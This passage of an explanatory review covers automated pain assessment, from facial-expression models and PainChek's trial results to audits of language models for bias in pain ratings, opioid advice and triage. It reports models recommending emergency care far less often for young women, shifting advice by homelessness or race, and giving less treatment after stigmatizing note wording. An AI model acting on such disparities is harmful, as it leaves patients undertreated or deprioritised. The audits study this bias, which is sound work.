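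We can't tell from these errors whether the models underrated pain, because an estimate two points too high counts the same as one two points too low. But regression to the mean alone would make them underrate severe pain. If the video-only model were calibrated, a correlation of 0.55 would mean it explains about 30% of the variation in patients' ratings, so a patient whose pain was four points worse than average would get an estimate only about 1.2 points worse than average.

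The coders' labels make strong pain even harder to learn. Of the archive's 48,398 frames, 83% have a PSPI of 0 and only 383 (0.8%) score 7 or more, according to frame counts in *Gender Fairness of Machine Learning Algorithms for Pain Detection* (Green, Shang and colleagues, 2025). A model can keep its average error small by almost never predicting strong pain. The network trained on these scores in *Personalized Automatic Estimation of Self-reported Pain Intensity from Facial Expressions* (Lopez Martinez, Rudovic and Picard, 2017) predicted low values well but failed on high ones.

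### Would patients' own ratings make better labels?

Training on self-reports did not clearly help with these videos. Xu and de Sa's network predicted the observer's rating and three of the patient's ratings at once. Its prediction of the observer's rating was a better guide to the patient's 10-point rating (1.72 points off) than its direct prediction of that rating (1.90 points off). Xu and de Sa suggest that observers' ratings are easier to learn because they are more consistent from person to person and depend only on what is visible.

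With only 25 patients, the observers' consistency may matter more than any tendency they share to underrate pain, but it would matter less in a much larger dataset. The result is a good reason to expect little from a small set of self-reports, but it is weak evidence for preferring observers' labels in general.

Lopez Martinez and colleagues tried to correct for how expressive each person is. They took an earlier video of the same patient, added one to both the observer's and the patient's pain ratings, and divided the observer's result by the patient's. If a patient reports an 8 and the observer sees a 2, the ratio is 3/9, or about 0.33, which means her face shows little of her pain. Giving the model the ratio from one such video reduced its average error from 3.67 points to 2.47. That is a large improvement, but the model started out very poor and still did no better than guessing the average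 across the whole archive, which is off by 2.44.

This correction requires at least one rating from the patient, so it can't help someone who has never been able to give one. It might help people with early dementia if staff record these patients' ratings while they can still give them.

### Age, dementia, sex and skin tone

Green and colleagues trained four models to tell frames with a PSPI of 0 from all others, and all four performed differently for men and women. But they count only 12 men and 13 women in the archive, so one or two unusual faces could produce such a difference. (Prkachin and Hammal give the share of women as 66%, so the count is uncertain.) Frames of the same people appeared in both the training and test data, which probably made the models look more accurate than they would be with strangers.

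The study also treated the coders' PSPI scores as correct for both sexes. If men hide their pain more than women do, those scores will be too low for men, and a model that copies the mistake will pass this kind of audit.

Older people are largely missing from the training data. *SynPAIN* (Taati, Muzammil and colleagues, 2025) points out that one widely used collection covers adults aged 20 to 65, while the average resident in long-term care is over 83. Wrinkles and the after-effects of a stroke change how an expression looks. General emotion-recognition models have a similar problem with age, though Gaya-Morey, Sanchez-Perez and colleagues (2025) reduced it with simple changes to training in *Bridging the gap in FER*.

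Taati and colleagues tested for such gaps by generating 10,710 pictures of artificial people, balanced by age, sex and ethnicity. The performance of existing pain models varied substantially across these groups. Nobody in the pictures was in pain, so the test shows that models respond unevenly to similar grimaces, but not how badly they would misjudge real patients. Adding generated older faces to the training data improved average precision, a measure of how well a model picks out pain, by 2.4 percentage points on real recordings.

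The results for dementia are more encouraging. Rezaei and colleagues, whose work Prkachin and Hammal describe, built a model that compares each frame with a reference image of the same person, which reduces errors caused by wrinkles and lopsided features. It had an AUC of 0.86 for people with dementia and 0.85 for older people without it. By 2025, researchers were testing it in four nursing homes in Saskatchewan.

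Those figures measure agreement with coders, and equal agreement doesn't guarantee that a score means the same thing in both groups. In one study, people with dementia showed stronger facial reactions to pain than people without it. They may have felt more pain or held back their reactions less.

The evidence on skin tone is the most limited. *TrustSkin* (2025) examined a dataset for reading emotions, not pain, and found that fewer than 2% of the images showed people in the darkest skin-tone group. It is hard to find a study that reports how a pain model's errors on real patients vary with skin tone.

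### PainChek

The best-known tool in use is PainChek, a phone and tablet app for assessing pain in people who cannot reliably report it. Care homes and other services have used it since 2017, and its maker reports more than 12 million assessments.

Only nine of the 42 signs of pain that the PainChek app scores are facial. *Evaluation of the psychometric properties of PainChek in older general hospital patients* describes a three-second scan that checks the face for these nine. The carer then completes a checklist of the other 33, which cover voice, movement, behaviour, activity and the body. Each sign present adds one point, and the total determines the category: 0–6 is no pain, 7–11 mild, 12–15 moderate and 16–42 severe.

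If PainChek's camera detects all nine facial signs but the carer ticks no others, the result is only "mild". A "severe" result needs at least seven ticks from the carer. PainChek can therefore underrate pain when a carer overlooks signs, however well it reads the face.

For its US trial, the company compared PainChek with the Abbey Pain Scale in 103 nursing-home residents with moderate to severe dementia. The Abbey scale is itself an observer's checklist. It scores six signs, including sounds, facial expression and changes in behaviour, for a total of 0 to 18 (*Pain in non-communicative older adults beyond dementia*). Two raters assessed each resident at the same time, one with each tool, without seeing the other's result. PainChek reports the findings on a support page, *Supported App Versions Operating Systems and Devices*.

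| Pain category | Agreement with the Abbey scale | 95% confidence interval | Target | Met? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 92.6% | 88.7–96.8% | Lower limit above 85% | Yes |
| Mild | 69.1% | 62.0–76.1% | Lower limit above 73% | No |
| Moderate | 75.0% | 65.4–86.8% | Estimate above 73% | Yes |
| Severe | 83.3% | 66.7–100% | Estimate above 73% | Yes |

The targets for moderate and severe pain were easier to meet than the one for mild pain, and the results for both would have failed under the mild-pain rule. In its *European Patent announcement*, the company summed up the trial as showing "accurate pain category assessments", which is more favorable than the results justify.

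PainChek was more consistent than the Abbey scale when raters repeated an assessment (an intraclass correlation of 0.73 against 0.59). But only 25% of its "severe" results were severe the second time. That figure is imprecise because few residents had severe pain, and the company warns that it is uncertain how well the app assesses severe pain. The company also reports that race and ethnicity did not affect the results, though the residents were less diverse than the US population.

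Studies elsewhere have also compared PainChek with the Abbey scale. *Evaluation of the Psychometric Properties of PainChek® in UK Aged Care Residents* (Babicova, Cross and colleagues, 2021) reports 302 paired assessments of 22 people. Yet *Psychometric properties of pain measurements for people living with dementia*, a systematic review, found only limited evidence for the Abbey scale overall. If the Abbey scale misses some of residents' pain, PainChek can miss the same pain and still agree with the scale perfectly.

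The FDA authorised the PainChek app in October 2025, after regulators in Australia, the European Union, the UK and Singapore had cleared it. The FDA's authorisation covers only non-verbal nursing-home residents with moderate to severe dementia. Staff may use the app to assist their assessment, but not as a stand-alone diagnostic tool. The FDA's list of risks includes falsely low scores that leave pain untreated.

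### With and without the patient's own answer

For people who cannot report their pain, the realistic alternative to a face score is whatever a busy carer notices. Taati and colleagues note that experts recommend frequent pain checks in dementia care, but many homes don't do them because of the cost. Untreated pain can also make residents agitated or aggressive, and staff may not recognise this as a sign of pain. A tool that prompts someone to check 42 signs every week could be an improvement even if its scores are too low, because staff could still see whether a resident gets worse or responds to a painkiller.

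*Faces of Pain in Dementia* also argues that automating the facial part reduces the observer bias that leads staff to underestimate pain. That is plausible for the nine signs the camera detects, but the carer still judges the other 33. The US trial measured agreement with another scale, so it can't show whether residents ended up in less pain.

A low score is the most dangerous result, because many people in pain show nothing on their faces. Prkachin and Hammal describe facial expression as a late signal, which makes a grimace strong evidence of pain but its absence weak evidence of comfort. Othman et al. (2021) found that pain induced in the laboratory often did not show on people's faces. Their best models outperformed human observers by only 6% to 7%, and the humans did poorly. Diseases that affect movement make the problem worse. *Using AI to Detect Pain through Facial Expressions* points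 out that patients with Parkinson's disease, for example, may not make the movements that the PSPI counts.

When a patient can answer, PainChek tells staff to use a 0–10 self-rating instead of the face scan. For people whose ability to communicate comes and goes, it suggests either method or both. Suppose one of these people rates her pain an 8, but the app scores it 5 out of 42, which it classifies as no pain. A nurse who already doubts her now has a medical device's score to support that doubt. The nurse should believe the 8 unless there is a specific reason to think the resident misunderstood the question.

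Insurers and courts might also want software that is supposed to detect faked pain. In one experiment, a program distinguished real pain from pretended pain 88% of the time, while untrained people were right 49% of the time. But the experiment used ice-cold water to cause the real pain and had volunteers act out the fake pain, conditions very unlike a dispute over someone's chronic back pain. Prkachin and Hammal think such uses would be open to abuse and unlikely to prove anything.

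## Do language models rate pain differently by race or sex?

Language models often work from a written case that states the patient's race and sex. Researchers have repeatedly tested whether these details change a model's pain ratings, and in the most thorough test so far, the details made almost no difference. But a model can give two patients the same pain rating and still recommend different drugs for them, or recommend the emergency room for only one of them.

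### How a vignette audit works

Most of the evidence comes from vignette audits. Researchers give a model the same written case several times, changing only one detail, such as "white man" to "Black man", so a consistent difference in the answers must come from that detail. Hoffman and colleagues tested medical trainees in a similar way, but a person would notice reading the same case twice, and each trainee saw two different illnesses. A model handles each request separately, so researchers can show it the same case for every kind of patient.

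Differences by race or sex are hard to measure because a model may answer the same question differently each time. It calculates probabilities for the next piece of text and usually picks at random according to them. The noise floor is how often its answer changes when researchers repeat the identical question.

In *Instability Floors*, Bellibatlu, Singh and colleagues (2026) measured how often a model's decisions change when it is given the same case again. The model worked through each case in several steps, from triage to prescribing. They ran 16 invented cases ten times each and compared every pair of runs. The decisions differed in 8.7% of comparisons, ranging from 2.2% for moving a patient to intensive care to 17.9% for advising caution with controlled drugs such as opioids. Across six models, the overall figure ranged from 2.5% to 23.7%. So if 9% of decisions change when auditors change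 a patient's race, race may not be the cause.

But a model can be unfair even if its result is close to the noise floor. Suppose a model offers an opioid to a white patient 50% of the time and to an otherwise identical Black patient 40% of the time. If we ask twice about the white patient, the two answers will differ 50% of the time. If we ask once about each patient, the answers will also differ 50% of the time (0.5 × 0.6 + 0.5 × 0.4), so the rate of changed answers doesn't reveal the gap of ten percentage points.

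Bellibatlu and colleagues give the general formula for a yes-or-no decision:

rate of changed answers = average of the two noise floors + (difference in probability)²

In the example, the noise floors are 50% for the white patient and 48% for the Black patient, an average of 49%. The ten-point gap adds only one percentage point (0.1²).

A better method is to count which way the answers change. In 1,000 such cases, about 300 would favour the white patient and 200 the Black patient, a split that would almost never occur by chance. This method can miss a bias that favours one group in some cases and the other group in the rest, because the two cancel out.

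An audit's results can look more alarming than they are if it doesn't measure how much a model's answers vary when the same case is repeated. In *Evaluating the Presence of Sex Bias in Clinical Reasoning*, Tsintsiper, Wong and colleagues (2026) asked four models for the five most likely diagnoses in cases where the patient's sex should not have mattered. Changing the sex changed at least one diagnosis in 58% to 78% of cases, depending on the model. But the lists for men and women also became less alike when the researchers made the answers more random, so at least some of the difference was probably random variation.

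### Results from older models

An early test used Q-Pain, a 2021 dataset of invented cases in which a doctor must decide whether to offer a patient an opioid. According to Young and Matthews, its creators found statistically significant differences in how GPT-2 and GPT-3 treated patients of different races and genders. OpenAI built those models before developers routinely trained models to follow instructions and avoid offensive answers. The result therefore shows that a model can pick up such differences from ordinary text, but it is weak evidence about current models.

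In 2023, chatbots still sometimes repeated false claims about race and pain. For *Large language models propagate race-based medicine*, researchers asked several chatbots whether Black and white patients have different pain thresholds. GPT-4 correctly answered every time that they do not, but Claude sometimes claimed a biological difference. All the models gave false information about racial differences in skin thickness.

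In *Racial Differences in Pain Assessment and False Beliefs About Race*, Deb and Rodman (2024) repeated Hoffman and colleagues' experiment on GPT-4 and Google's Gemini Pro. They gave the models the age, sex and year of training of each of the 222 original trainees, and had the models rate the same two patients' pain and the same statements about race. Gemini Pro endorsed 24% of the false statements, compared with 12% for the trainees and 9% for GPT-4.

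Deb and Rodman found no significant difference in pain ratings by race overall. Black patients were less likely than white patients to get a high pain rating only when the rater, human or AI, endorsed more of the false statements. Mitchell (2024) misreported this in *All Too Human*, a press release from Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center in Boston, where Rodman works, writing that both humans and AI underassessed Black patients' pain "across the board".

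Even that is weak evidence about the models, because the analysis combined their answers with those of the trainees, who were already known to show this pattern. When Deb and Rodman analyzed GPT-4, Gemini Pro and the trainees separately, they found no statistically significant differences between Black and white patients.

In *Racial, ethnic, and sex bias in large language model opioid recommendations*, Cameron Young, Enichen and colleagues (2024) tested GPT-4 and Gemini on 40 real cases of headache, back pain, abdominal pain, and muscle or joint pain. They wrote 12 versions of each case to cover every combination of race or ethnicity and sex. The patient's race, ethnicity or sex did not affect the models' pain ratings or the drugs and doses they recommended. Gemini recommended strong opioids more often than GPT-4 did.

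Marc Succi, one of the study's researchers, overstated the result when he said in Mass General Brigham's *Generative AI model shows no racial or sex differences in opioid recommendations* that the study showed AI "has the ability to reduce bias". As Young and Matthews point out, the study didn't measure how much the model's answers vary by chance, so it is unclear how large a difference it could have detected. Even fair advice from a model would reduce bias only if doctors followed it.

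### Seventeen models and eight kinds of patient

Young and Matthews's much larger audit, from November 2026, deals with several of these problems. They tested 17 models from companies including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and DeepSeek. They ran some models in more than one way, for example with step-by-step reasoning on and off, and collected 58,080 responses from 24 configurations.

The patient was a man or a woman, and white, Black, Hispanic or Asian. Half of the test stated the patient's sex and race directly. The other half implied them with names, such as Emily Walsh or Jamal Washington, because developers train models to handle topics like race carefully, and a model might show less bias than usual when given an explicit label. Audits outside medicine have found that models disadvantage applicants whose names suggest that they are women or belong to a racial minority.

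All 24 model configurations answered six cases that the researchers had drafted with a language model's help, and 17 also answered 50 Q-Pain cases written by a clinician. For each patient, the models rated pain from 0 to 10 and made a decision about opioid treatment. The cases described the patient's condition but gave no pain score, because in a pilot that included scores, the models had mostly copied them.

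The researchers compared each of the other seven kinds of patient with a white man in the same case, for a total of 1,386 comparisons. With so many comparisons, some would look significant by chance, so they applied a correction across the whole study. After the correction, none of the differences was statistically significant.

The differences in pain ratings were also tiny. The largest on the Q-Pain cases was 0.17 points out of 10, and for 237 of the 238 comparisons the researchers could rule out an average difference of more than a quarter of a point. Changing the patient's identity typically changed a model's answers only half a percentage point more often than repeating the identical question did.

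Six differences remained statistically significant under a less strict correction, which considered only seven comparisons at a time within one model. All six favoured Black patients.

| Model | Patient compared with a white man | Difference |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, reasoning off | Black man | Pain rated 0.15 points higher |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, reasoning on | Black man | Pain rated 0.15 points higher |
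| gpt-oss 120B, low reasoning effort | Black woman | Pain rated 0.16 points higher |
| Beam | Black woman | Pain rated 0.17 points higher |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, reasoning on | Black man | Opioid offered 10.3 percentage points more often |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, reasoning on | Black woman | Opioid offered 10.0 percentage points more often |

All six came from cases that stated the patient's race. In those cases, 15 of the 17 configurations rated Black patients' pain slightly higher on average than white patients', typically by 0.03 points. This pattern was weaker when only a name suggested the patient's race. Young and Matthews suggest that training may have taught models to respond with special care to racial labels, but they did not test this. A difference of 0.03 points would not matter to any patient, but an extra opioid offer in one out of ten cases could matter.

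When names were the only clue to a patient's race and sex, Google's Gemma 3 rated the pain of all seven other groups slightly higher than white men's. Most of that difference came from one name, Greg Baker, which had an average rating of 7.67. The other 15 names averaged between 7.73 and 7.83, and Todd Walsh, the other white man, averaged 7.77. If the researchers had used only Greg Baker for that group, they might have mistaken the effect of one name for bias against white men.

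The results on opioids are less reassuring than those on pain ratings. In the first part of the study, four models answered the six cases, and Young and Matthews could not rule out differences of about 20 percentage points in how often patients got a strong opioid. The 50 Q-Pain cases allowed more precise estimates, but differences of up to about 16 points in opioid offers remained possible. The clinician who wrote these cases considered an opioid appropriate in all of them, and nine of the 17 configurations offered one to the white man at least 95% of the time. In such clear-cut cases, a mild bias against some patients may be too weak to change the decision. Cases in which doctors could reasonably disagree would be a harder test.

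The choice of model made a much bigger difference than the patient's identity. For a white man in the Q-Pain cases, Gemma 3 recommended the high opioid dose in 6% of responses, and Meta's Llama 3.2 in 93%. Results also varied with how the researchers ran the same model. The 6% figure for Gemma 3 came from a compressed copy on their own computer. When they used an uncompressed copy through a commercial service, with different software and a different prompt format, it chose the high dose in 31% of responses. A hospital that tests one version of a model therefore can't assume the results hold for another.

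The study has other limits. The researchers did not register their hypotheses in advance, and they tested only short answers to single questions in English. The commercial models they used from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google were cheaper ones (GPT-4.1 mini, Claude Haiku 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Flash), so the companies' strongest models may behave differently. Still, the researchers would probably have noticed if these models had a strong tendency to rate Black patients' or women's pain lower.

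### Similar ratings, different decisions

Other audits have found larger differences in what models recommend. *LLM-Guided Pain Management* (Omar, Soffer and colleagues, 2025) tested ten models on 1,000 invented cases of acute pain, half of them involving cancer. Each case had 34 versions. One mentioned only a "patient", and the other 33 added details such as race, income, housing, sexual orientation or gender identity. The models answered ten questions about each version, giving about 3.4 million responses in total.

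The models' pain scores were almost identical across the groups. This is weak evidence of unbiased judgement, because every case stated the patient's own pain score and the models could repeat it. Their other answers varied more. In the cases without cancer, they recommended an opioid for about 38% of patients with no label, 41% of homeless Black patients and 36% of low-income patients. In the cancer cases, they recommended one for 80% of patients with no label and 85% of homeless Black patients.

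Homelessness seems to have mattered much more than race. Among patients without cancer, the odds of an opioid recommendation were 1.73 times as high for homeless Black patients as for patients with no label, but they were also 1.61 times as high for homeless white patients. (These ratios look large next to the percentages because they compare versions of the same case, and many cases lead to the same recommendation whoever the patient is.)

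The models also rated some patients as riskier than others. The researchers combined each model's estimates of addiction risk, drug-seeking and failure to follow treatment into one risk score. In the cases without cancer, the score averaged 2.8 for patients with no label, 4.3 for homeless patients and 2.5 for high-income patients. The models did not consistently withhold opioids from patients with higher risk scores. Homeless and low-income patients both scored higher than patients with no label, but the models recommended more opioids for homeless patients and fewer for low-income patients.

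The models also classified psychological stress as affecting the pain of 39% of white patients without cancer and 84% of homeless Black patients, even though both groups had the same pain scores. A doctor who read that stress was affecting a patient's pain might spend less time looking for a physical cause.

Newer models don't necessarily do better. *New Model, Old Risks?* (Omar, Agbareia and colleagues, 2025), by much of the same team, tested GPT-5 on 500 emergency cases and found that its decisions varied with patients' social labels at least as much as GPT-4o's did.

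### Young women and the emergency room

Wong (2026), in *Gender-Dependent Diagnostic Substitution in LLM Medical Triage*, found a much larger difference with a single invented case. The patient has had a constant headache for two weeks, with blurred vision, spots before the eyes and nausea most mornings. Wong changed only the patient's age and gender and gave each version to three models 30 times. This was enough to estimate how often a model sent each patient to the emergency room, and it makes random variation an unlikely explanation for large gaps.

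| Model | 25-year-old men sent to the emergency room | 25-year-old women sent to the emergency room |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 23% | 0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 97% | 7% |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 67% | 7% |

The models rated the severity of the illness at about 7 to 9 out of 10 for both men and women. An audit of these ratings alone would have missed almost all of the gap between how often the models referred men and women to the emergency room. For 65-year-old patients, that gap disappeared, and all three models referred at least 90% of both men and women.

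Wong attributes the gap to the diagnoses the models suggested. For young women, they tended to suggest idiopathic intracranial hypertension, a rise in pressure around the brain with no known cause. For men, they more often suggested a tumour or other growth, which makes an emergency visit seem more necessary. Idiopathic intracranial hypertension is five to nine times as common in women as in men, and mostly affects women of childbearing age, so it was a reasonable diagnosis to consider. But it can cause permanent vision loss, and Wong argues that these symptoms need urgent investigation whichever diagnosis is correct.

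The diagnosis can't be the whole explanation, though. Claude mentioned intracranial hypertension for every 25-year-old, man or woman, but it sent nearly all of the men to the emergency room, apparently because it usually listed a possible growth for them too. It gave the same diagnosis to 87% of 38-year-old women but sent all of them to the emergency room. It is unclear why age made such a difference.

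The result also comes from one case and one set of instructions. Wong did not ask any doctors what they would have done, and many of the "doctor appointment" answers for women called for a prompt or urgent assessment. The result therefore doesn't establish that these models generally send women to emergency care less often than men. It does show that a model can recommend very different care for two patients while rating their illness as about equally severe.

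### When teams of models decide

Some developers have several copies of a model discuss a case before deciding, hoping that the copies will correct each other's mistakes. In *Disparity Laundering*, Wang, Wang and Yang (2026) tested whether this also removes bias. They used 120 real emergency cases and changed only the patient's race. Five copies of the same model first assessed each case separately, then discussed it and agreed on a triage level from 1 (most urgent) to 5. The researchers tested five models and four ways of organising the discussion, for 20 combinations in all.

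All 20 models gave Black patients more urgent triage on average. The differences were small, between 0.02 and 0.07 of a triage level, which is equivalent to moving between one in 50 and one in 14 Black patients up one level.

The models were already biased before the discussion. Working alone, they changed their triage decision in 6% to 11% of comparisons when the patient's race changed from white to Black. That rate alone could be noise, but the direction of the changes makes chance a poor explanation. One model rated the Black patient as more urgent 99 times and the white patient as more urgent 11 times. The other four models leaned the same way, though in most cases less strongly.

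Checking the teams' accuracy would not have revealed this difference. For 60 of the cases, Wang and colleagues could compare the decisions with the triage level in the hospital's data, and the teams were wrong by about the same amount for Black and white patients. This can happen even when the decisions differ. If the recorded level is 3, a model that gives the Black patient a 2 and the white patient a 4 is off by one level for both, but the Black patient would be seen first.

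Telling the models to be fair at the final decision did not narrow the gap, and neither did removing all mention of race at that stage. By then, the copies had already turned their initial assessments into triage levels and test orders. Telling each copy from the start to correct its own bias widened the gap in 17 of the 20 teams.

The gap between the copies' answers for Black and white versions of the patient shrank when the researchers gave each copy a different version, so that the discussion included both. In teams where every copy could see all the others' answers, the gap shrank by 67% to 94%. A simpler solution was to remove race from the case before any copy saw it. This eliminated the gap by definition and hardly changed accuracy, though clues to race are harder to remove from real records.

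Wang and colleagues count more urgent triage for Black patients as a harm, because race rather than illness then affects who is seen first, and because someone else in a crowded emergency department has to wait. Human clinicians have often undertreated Black patients' pain, so the result is also evidence against the idea that models simply copy clinicians' biases. The differences also favoured Black patients in Young and Matthews's study, while young women fared worse in Wong's case.

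### Why equal ratings don't settle the matter

A model can learn different habits for rating pain and for deciding how to treat it. It could learn them from the German air-rescue records, in which women had the same average pain score as men but received opioids less often. Text about homeless people may often mention opioids without giving any particular pain score, which could explain why the models tested by Omar and colleagues changed their recommendations but not their ratings.

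A doctor deciding whether to prescribe an opioid also considers the diagnosis, the risk of addiction and whether the patient will come back for a check-up, not just pain. If a model's assumptions about any of these vary with the patient's race, sex or income, its recommendation can vary too, even when the pain scores are identical. Checking whether a model treats patients equally therefore requires testing its decisions directly.

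Even if ratings and decisions were equal for every group, both could still be wrong, because a vignette audit can't detect underestimation that affects every group. For each of the six cases by Young and Matthews, Llama 3.2 gave one fixed pain rating, whoever the patient was and however often the researchers asked. Its ratings were therefore equal across groups, but nobody knows whether they were right, because the patients were invented and had no real pain to compare them with.

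The models' ratings may have been too low, but the evidence is weak. The pilot versions of the six cases stated pain scores that averaged 8.5. Without those scores, the four models' average ratings were between 7.1 and 7.8. We would expect lower ratings if models had learned from clinicians to underrate pain, but the researchers had invented the stated scores. To test this, researchers would need cases from real patients who had scored their own pain, and would have to hide those scores from the model.

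## Do language models believe the patient or the note?

Before their main audit of race and sex, Young and Matthews ran a pilot with six short cases of acute pain. Each case included the patient's own score, such as "Rates pain 9/10". They told four models to act as an emergency physician and give their own assessment of the patient's true pain, but the models mostly repeated the patient's score. The researchers then replaced the score with a description of the patient's behavior, such as pacing the room and grimacing.

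| Model | Answers equal to the patient's score | Average rating with the score | Average rating with behaviour instead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 14B | 100% | 8.5 | 7.1 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 100% | 8.5 | 7.3 |
| Gemma 3 12B | 83.3% | 8.3 | 7.7 |
| Ministral 3 14B | 60.8% | 8.3 | 7.6 |

The patients' scores averaged 8.5. Judging by the published figures, Gemma 3 repeated all of them except the highest, a 10 for a broken thigh bone, which it lowered to 9 every time. Gemma 3 also recommended a strong opioid more often when the score was included, in 47% of answers compared with 29% without it, while the other three models' recommendations hardly changed.

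When the models weren't shown the patients' scores, they rated the pain 0.8 to 1.4 points lower than the patients supposedly had. That is close to the gap between nurses' and patients' ratings in emergency departments, but the evidence is only suggestive because the researchers invented the scores and no clinician reviewed the cases. A real patient who paced the room with a kidney stone, for example, might have rated the pain 7 instead of the score the researchers chose.

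The copying is also weak evidence that models trust patients, because the cases were a few lines long and gave no reason to doubt the patient. Real notes sometimes cast doubt on the patient, and more often when the patient is Black. A better test would keep the patient's rating of 10 in the note and change how the clinician writes about it.

### When the note doubts the patient

Huang, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial Intolerance*, ran this test on nine models, including GPT-5.4, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3 Flash. The team, at Johns Hopkins University, includes Mary Catherine Beach, who led the large study of doubting language in medical records. They wrote neutral notes about four invented patients: one with sickle cell disease, one with obesity and knee pain, one with cirrhosis (severe scarring of the liver) and one with fibromyalgia (a condition that causes widespread pain).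 They then replaced up to 21 phrases in each note with stigmatizing language, which doubts, blames or belittles the patient. There were seven phrases of each kind.

| Kind | Neutral | Stigmatizing |
|---|---|---|
| Doubt | still has 10/10 pain | is insisting that his pain is "still a 10" |
| Doubt | range of motion testing is limited by discomfort | poor effort with range of motion testing |
| Blame | sometimes requires more oxycodone than prescribed | frequently overuses oxycodone and runs out early |
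| Blame | could not always take his diuretics because of difficulties getting to the pharmacy | intermittently noncompliant with his diuretics because of "trouble" getting to the pharmacy |
| Belittling | 8–10 pain crises a year, typically needing opioids in the emergency department | narcotic dependent and in our ED frequently |
| Belittling | based on his own research, he believes he may have fibromyalgia | based on a Google search, he has decided he has fibromyalgia |

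The models chose one of four treatments for each patient. The researchers scored the least intensive option 0, the two middle options 50 and the most intensive 100.

| Patient | 0 points | 50 points | 100 points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sickle cell disease | Ketorolac, a non-opioid painkiller | Morphine 4 mg, or hydromorphone 1 mg | Hydromorphone 4 mg |
| Obesity and knee pain | Continue the current plan | MRI scan, or referral to a surgeon | Both |
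| Cirrhosis | Stress the importance of following treatment | Also admit him to drain excess fluid, or refer him for a transplant assessment | Both |
| Fibromyalgia | Stress the importance of following treatment | Also offer the drug pregabalin, or complete forms for changes at work | Both |

Each note had 15 wordings, ranging from a neutral one to one with all 21 phrases. Each wording had 128 versions that varied details such as the patient's name, age, gender and race, for a total of 1,920 versions per condition for every model.

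All nine models tended to choose less intensive treatment when the note contained stigmatizing language. A single phrase produced a statistically significant difference, and adding more phrases increased the effect. Phrases expressing doubt lowered the treatment scores most. The scores fell most for the fibromyalgia patient and least for the sickle cell patient. Huang and colleagues suggest that fibromyalgia is the most vulnerable because no laboratory test confirms it, so a model has little information beyond the patient's account and the clinician's opinion of it.

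The models also filled in a questionnaire designed to measure clinicians' attitudes. It asks how much empathy and respect the clinician has for the patient, and how likely the patient is to exaggerate discomfort or abuse drugs. Scores fell for every model and every condition, most sharply for sickle cell disease. Blame had the largest effect on these scores. A model's answer about respect is hard to interpret, but such answers could matter if the same model drafts messages to the patient.

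Wording had a far larger effect than the patient's name, age, gender or race. This fits the audits in which changing a patient's race or sex barely moved pain ratings. The comparison is slightly uneven, because 21 new phrases change much of a note, while changing the patient's race alters only a word or two.

Statistical significance also doesn't measure the size of the effect. The researchers set the models to vary their answers as little as possible, and the 128 versions of each note were nearly identical, so even a small shift could be statistically significant. All the versions in the study came from just four notes.

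### Did only the wording change?

Huang and colleagues say that they changed only the subjective wording and kept the objective clinical facts identical. The laboratory results and vital signs did stay the same, but some of the rewritten phrases change the clinical picture. A patient who "sometimes" needed extra oxycodone became one who "frequently" overused it. The stigmatizing sickle cell note omits the neutral note's statement that the patient typically needs opioids during a crisis, which bears directly on the dose. In the cirrhosis notes, a patient who "has remained abstinent" from alcohol for 18 months became one who "claims" to have done so, which a doctor considering a transplant might reasonably want to check.

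The doubting phrases are a cleaner, though imperfect, test because "still has 10/10 pain" and "is insisting that his pain is 'still a 10'" report the same pain score from the same patient. Doubt lowered the treatment scores more than blame or belittling did, so changed facts probably don't explain the whole effect.

A model might be right to give a patient's score less weight when the note says the patient "insists", because the clinician was in the room and may have had reason to doubt the patient's story. This would be sensible only if patients whom clinicians doubt usually do exaggerate, which Beach's study of real records did not check. But clinicians express doubt about Black patients more often, so a model that follows their wording could still underrate Black patients more, even if it never sees a patient's race and would ignore it if it did. Changing only the race in a neutrally worded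 case would not reveal this.

The treatment scale has a weakness too, because it counts more intervention as better care. Both versions of the sickle cell note describe a patient who is asleep but easy to wake and isn't keeping his oxygen mask on, so a careful doctor might hesitate to give him the largest opioid dose. Both versions of the knee note describe a joint with no significant swelling, which may not need both an MRI scan and a surgeon. But the right treatment for the knee doesn't depend on whether the clinician wrote "reports" or "claims", so if the less intensive option is correct, the models should also have chosen it after reading the neutral note.

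Huang and colleagues conclude that models "inherit and exacerbate" human biases. It's plausible that models inherit them, since the paper cites earlier experiments in which physicians and trainees also chose less aggressive treatment after reading stigmatizing notes. But no clinicians answered the questions in this study, so it can't show that models are more easily swayed than people.

### Can a model correct for the wording?

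Huang and colleagues tried two remedies on the model that had done worst for each condition. First, they had the model reason at length before answering. This reduced the effect of stigmatizing phrases but did not remove it, and it helped less when a note contained many of them. For the cirrhosis patient, Gemini's reasoning gave almost no protection when the note contained the most stigmatizing phrases.

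The second remedy was to have the model rewrite the note in neutral language and then decide based on its own rewrite. This worked less well than reasoning. Neither remedy improved the attitude scores much.

The researchers take the failed rewrites as a sign that models are bad at recognising stigmatizing language, but other research suggests that models can learn to do it. *Detecting stigmatizing language in clinical notes with large language models* reports that a small Llama 3 model, further trained on intensive-care notes, classified new notes as stigmatizing or not with 97.2% accuracy and did equally well on notes from another health system. Without such training, results vary more. George Mason University's *Can AI help make medical records less biased* (2026) reports that accuracy depends heavily on the model's size and settings, the instructions and the type of note.

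The failed rewrites may have a simpler cause. The neutral knee note says that the patient "did not have time" to attend an exercise class, while the stigmatizing one says that he "no-showed". The rewriting instructions didn't allow the model to add anything that wasn't in the note, so without the reason, the best it could write was "did not attend". If missing information is a large part of the problem, a better detector won't solve it, because the clinician has to record the reason in the first place.

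### Labels that move patients down the queue

The patients in *Artificial Intolerance* were invented, so nobody can say what care they needed. Philip Jarrett and colleagues at UT Southwestern Medical Center in Dallas avoided this problem by using records of real emergency patients from Stanford Medicine and Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center, whose later condition they knew. UT Southwestern's *Artificial intelligence-enabled triage tools may reflect human biases* (2026) describes how they paired patients who had seemed about equally ill on arrival, although only one of them later got much worse. They asked three open-source models which patient was more likely to deteriorate and should be seen first.

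Given only neutral clinical information, the models picked the right patient much more often than they would have by chance. The researchers then added one detail to that patient's summary to see whether the models changed their choice. The study included 221,556 comparisons covering 18 kinds of detail, and Alexander (2026) reports the main figures in *Scientists tested AI tools that help ERs decide who goes first*.

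| Detail added | Effect on the patient who later got worse |
|---|---|
| Frequent emergency visits | Lost priority in up to 9.4% of comparisons, with harm in every model and at both hospitals |
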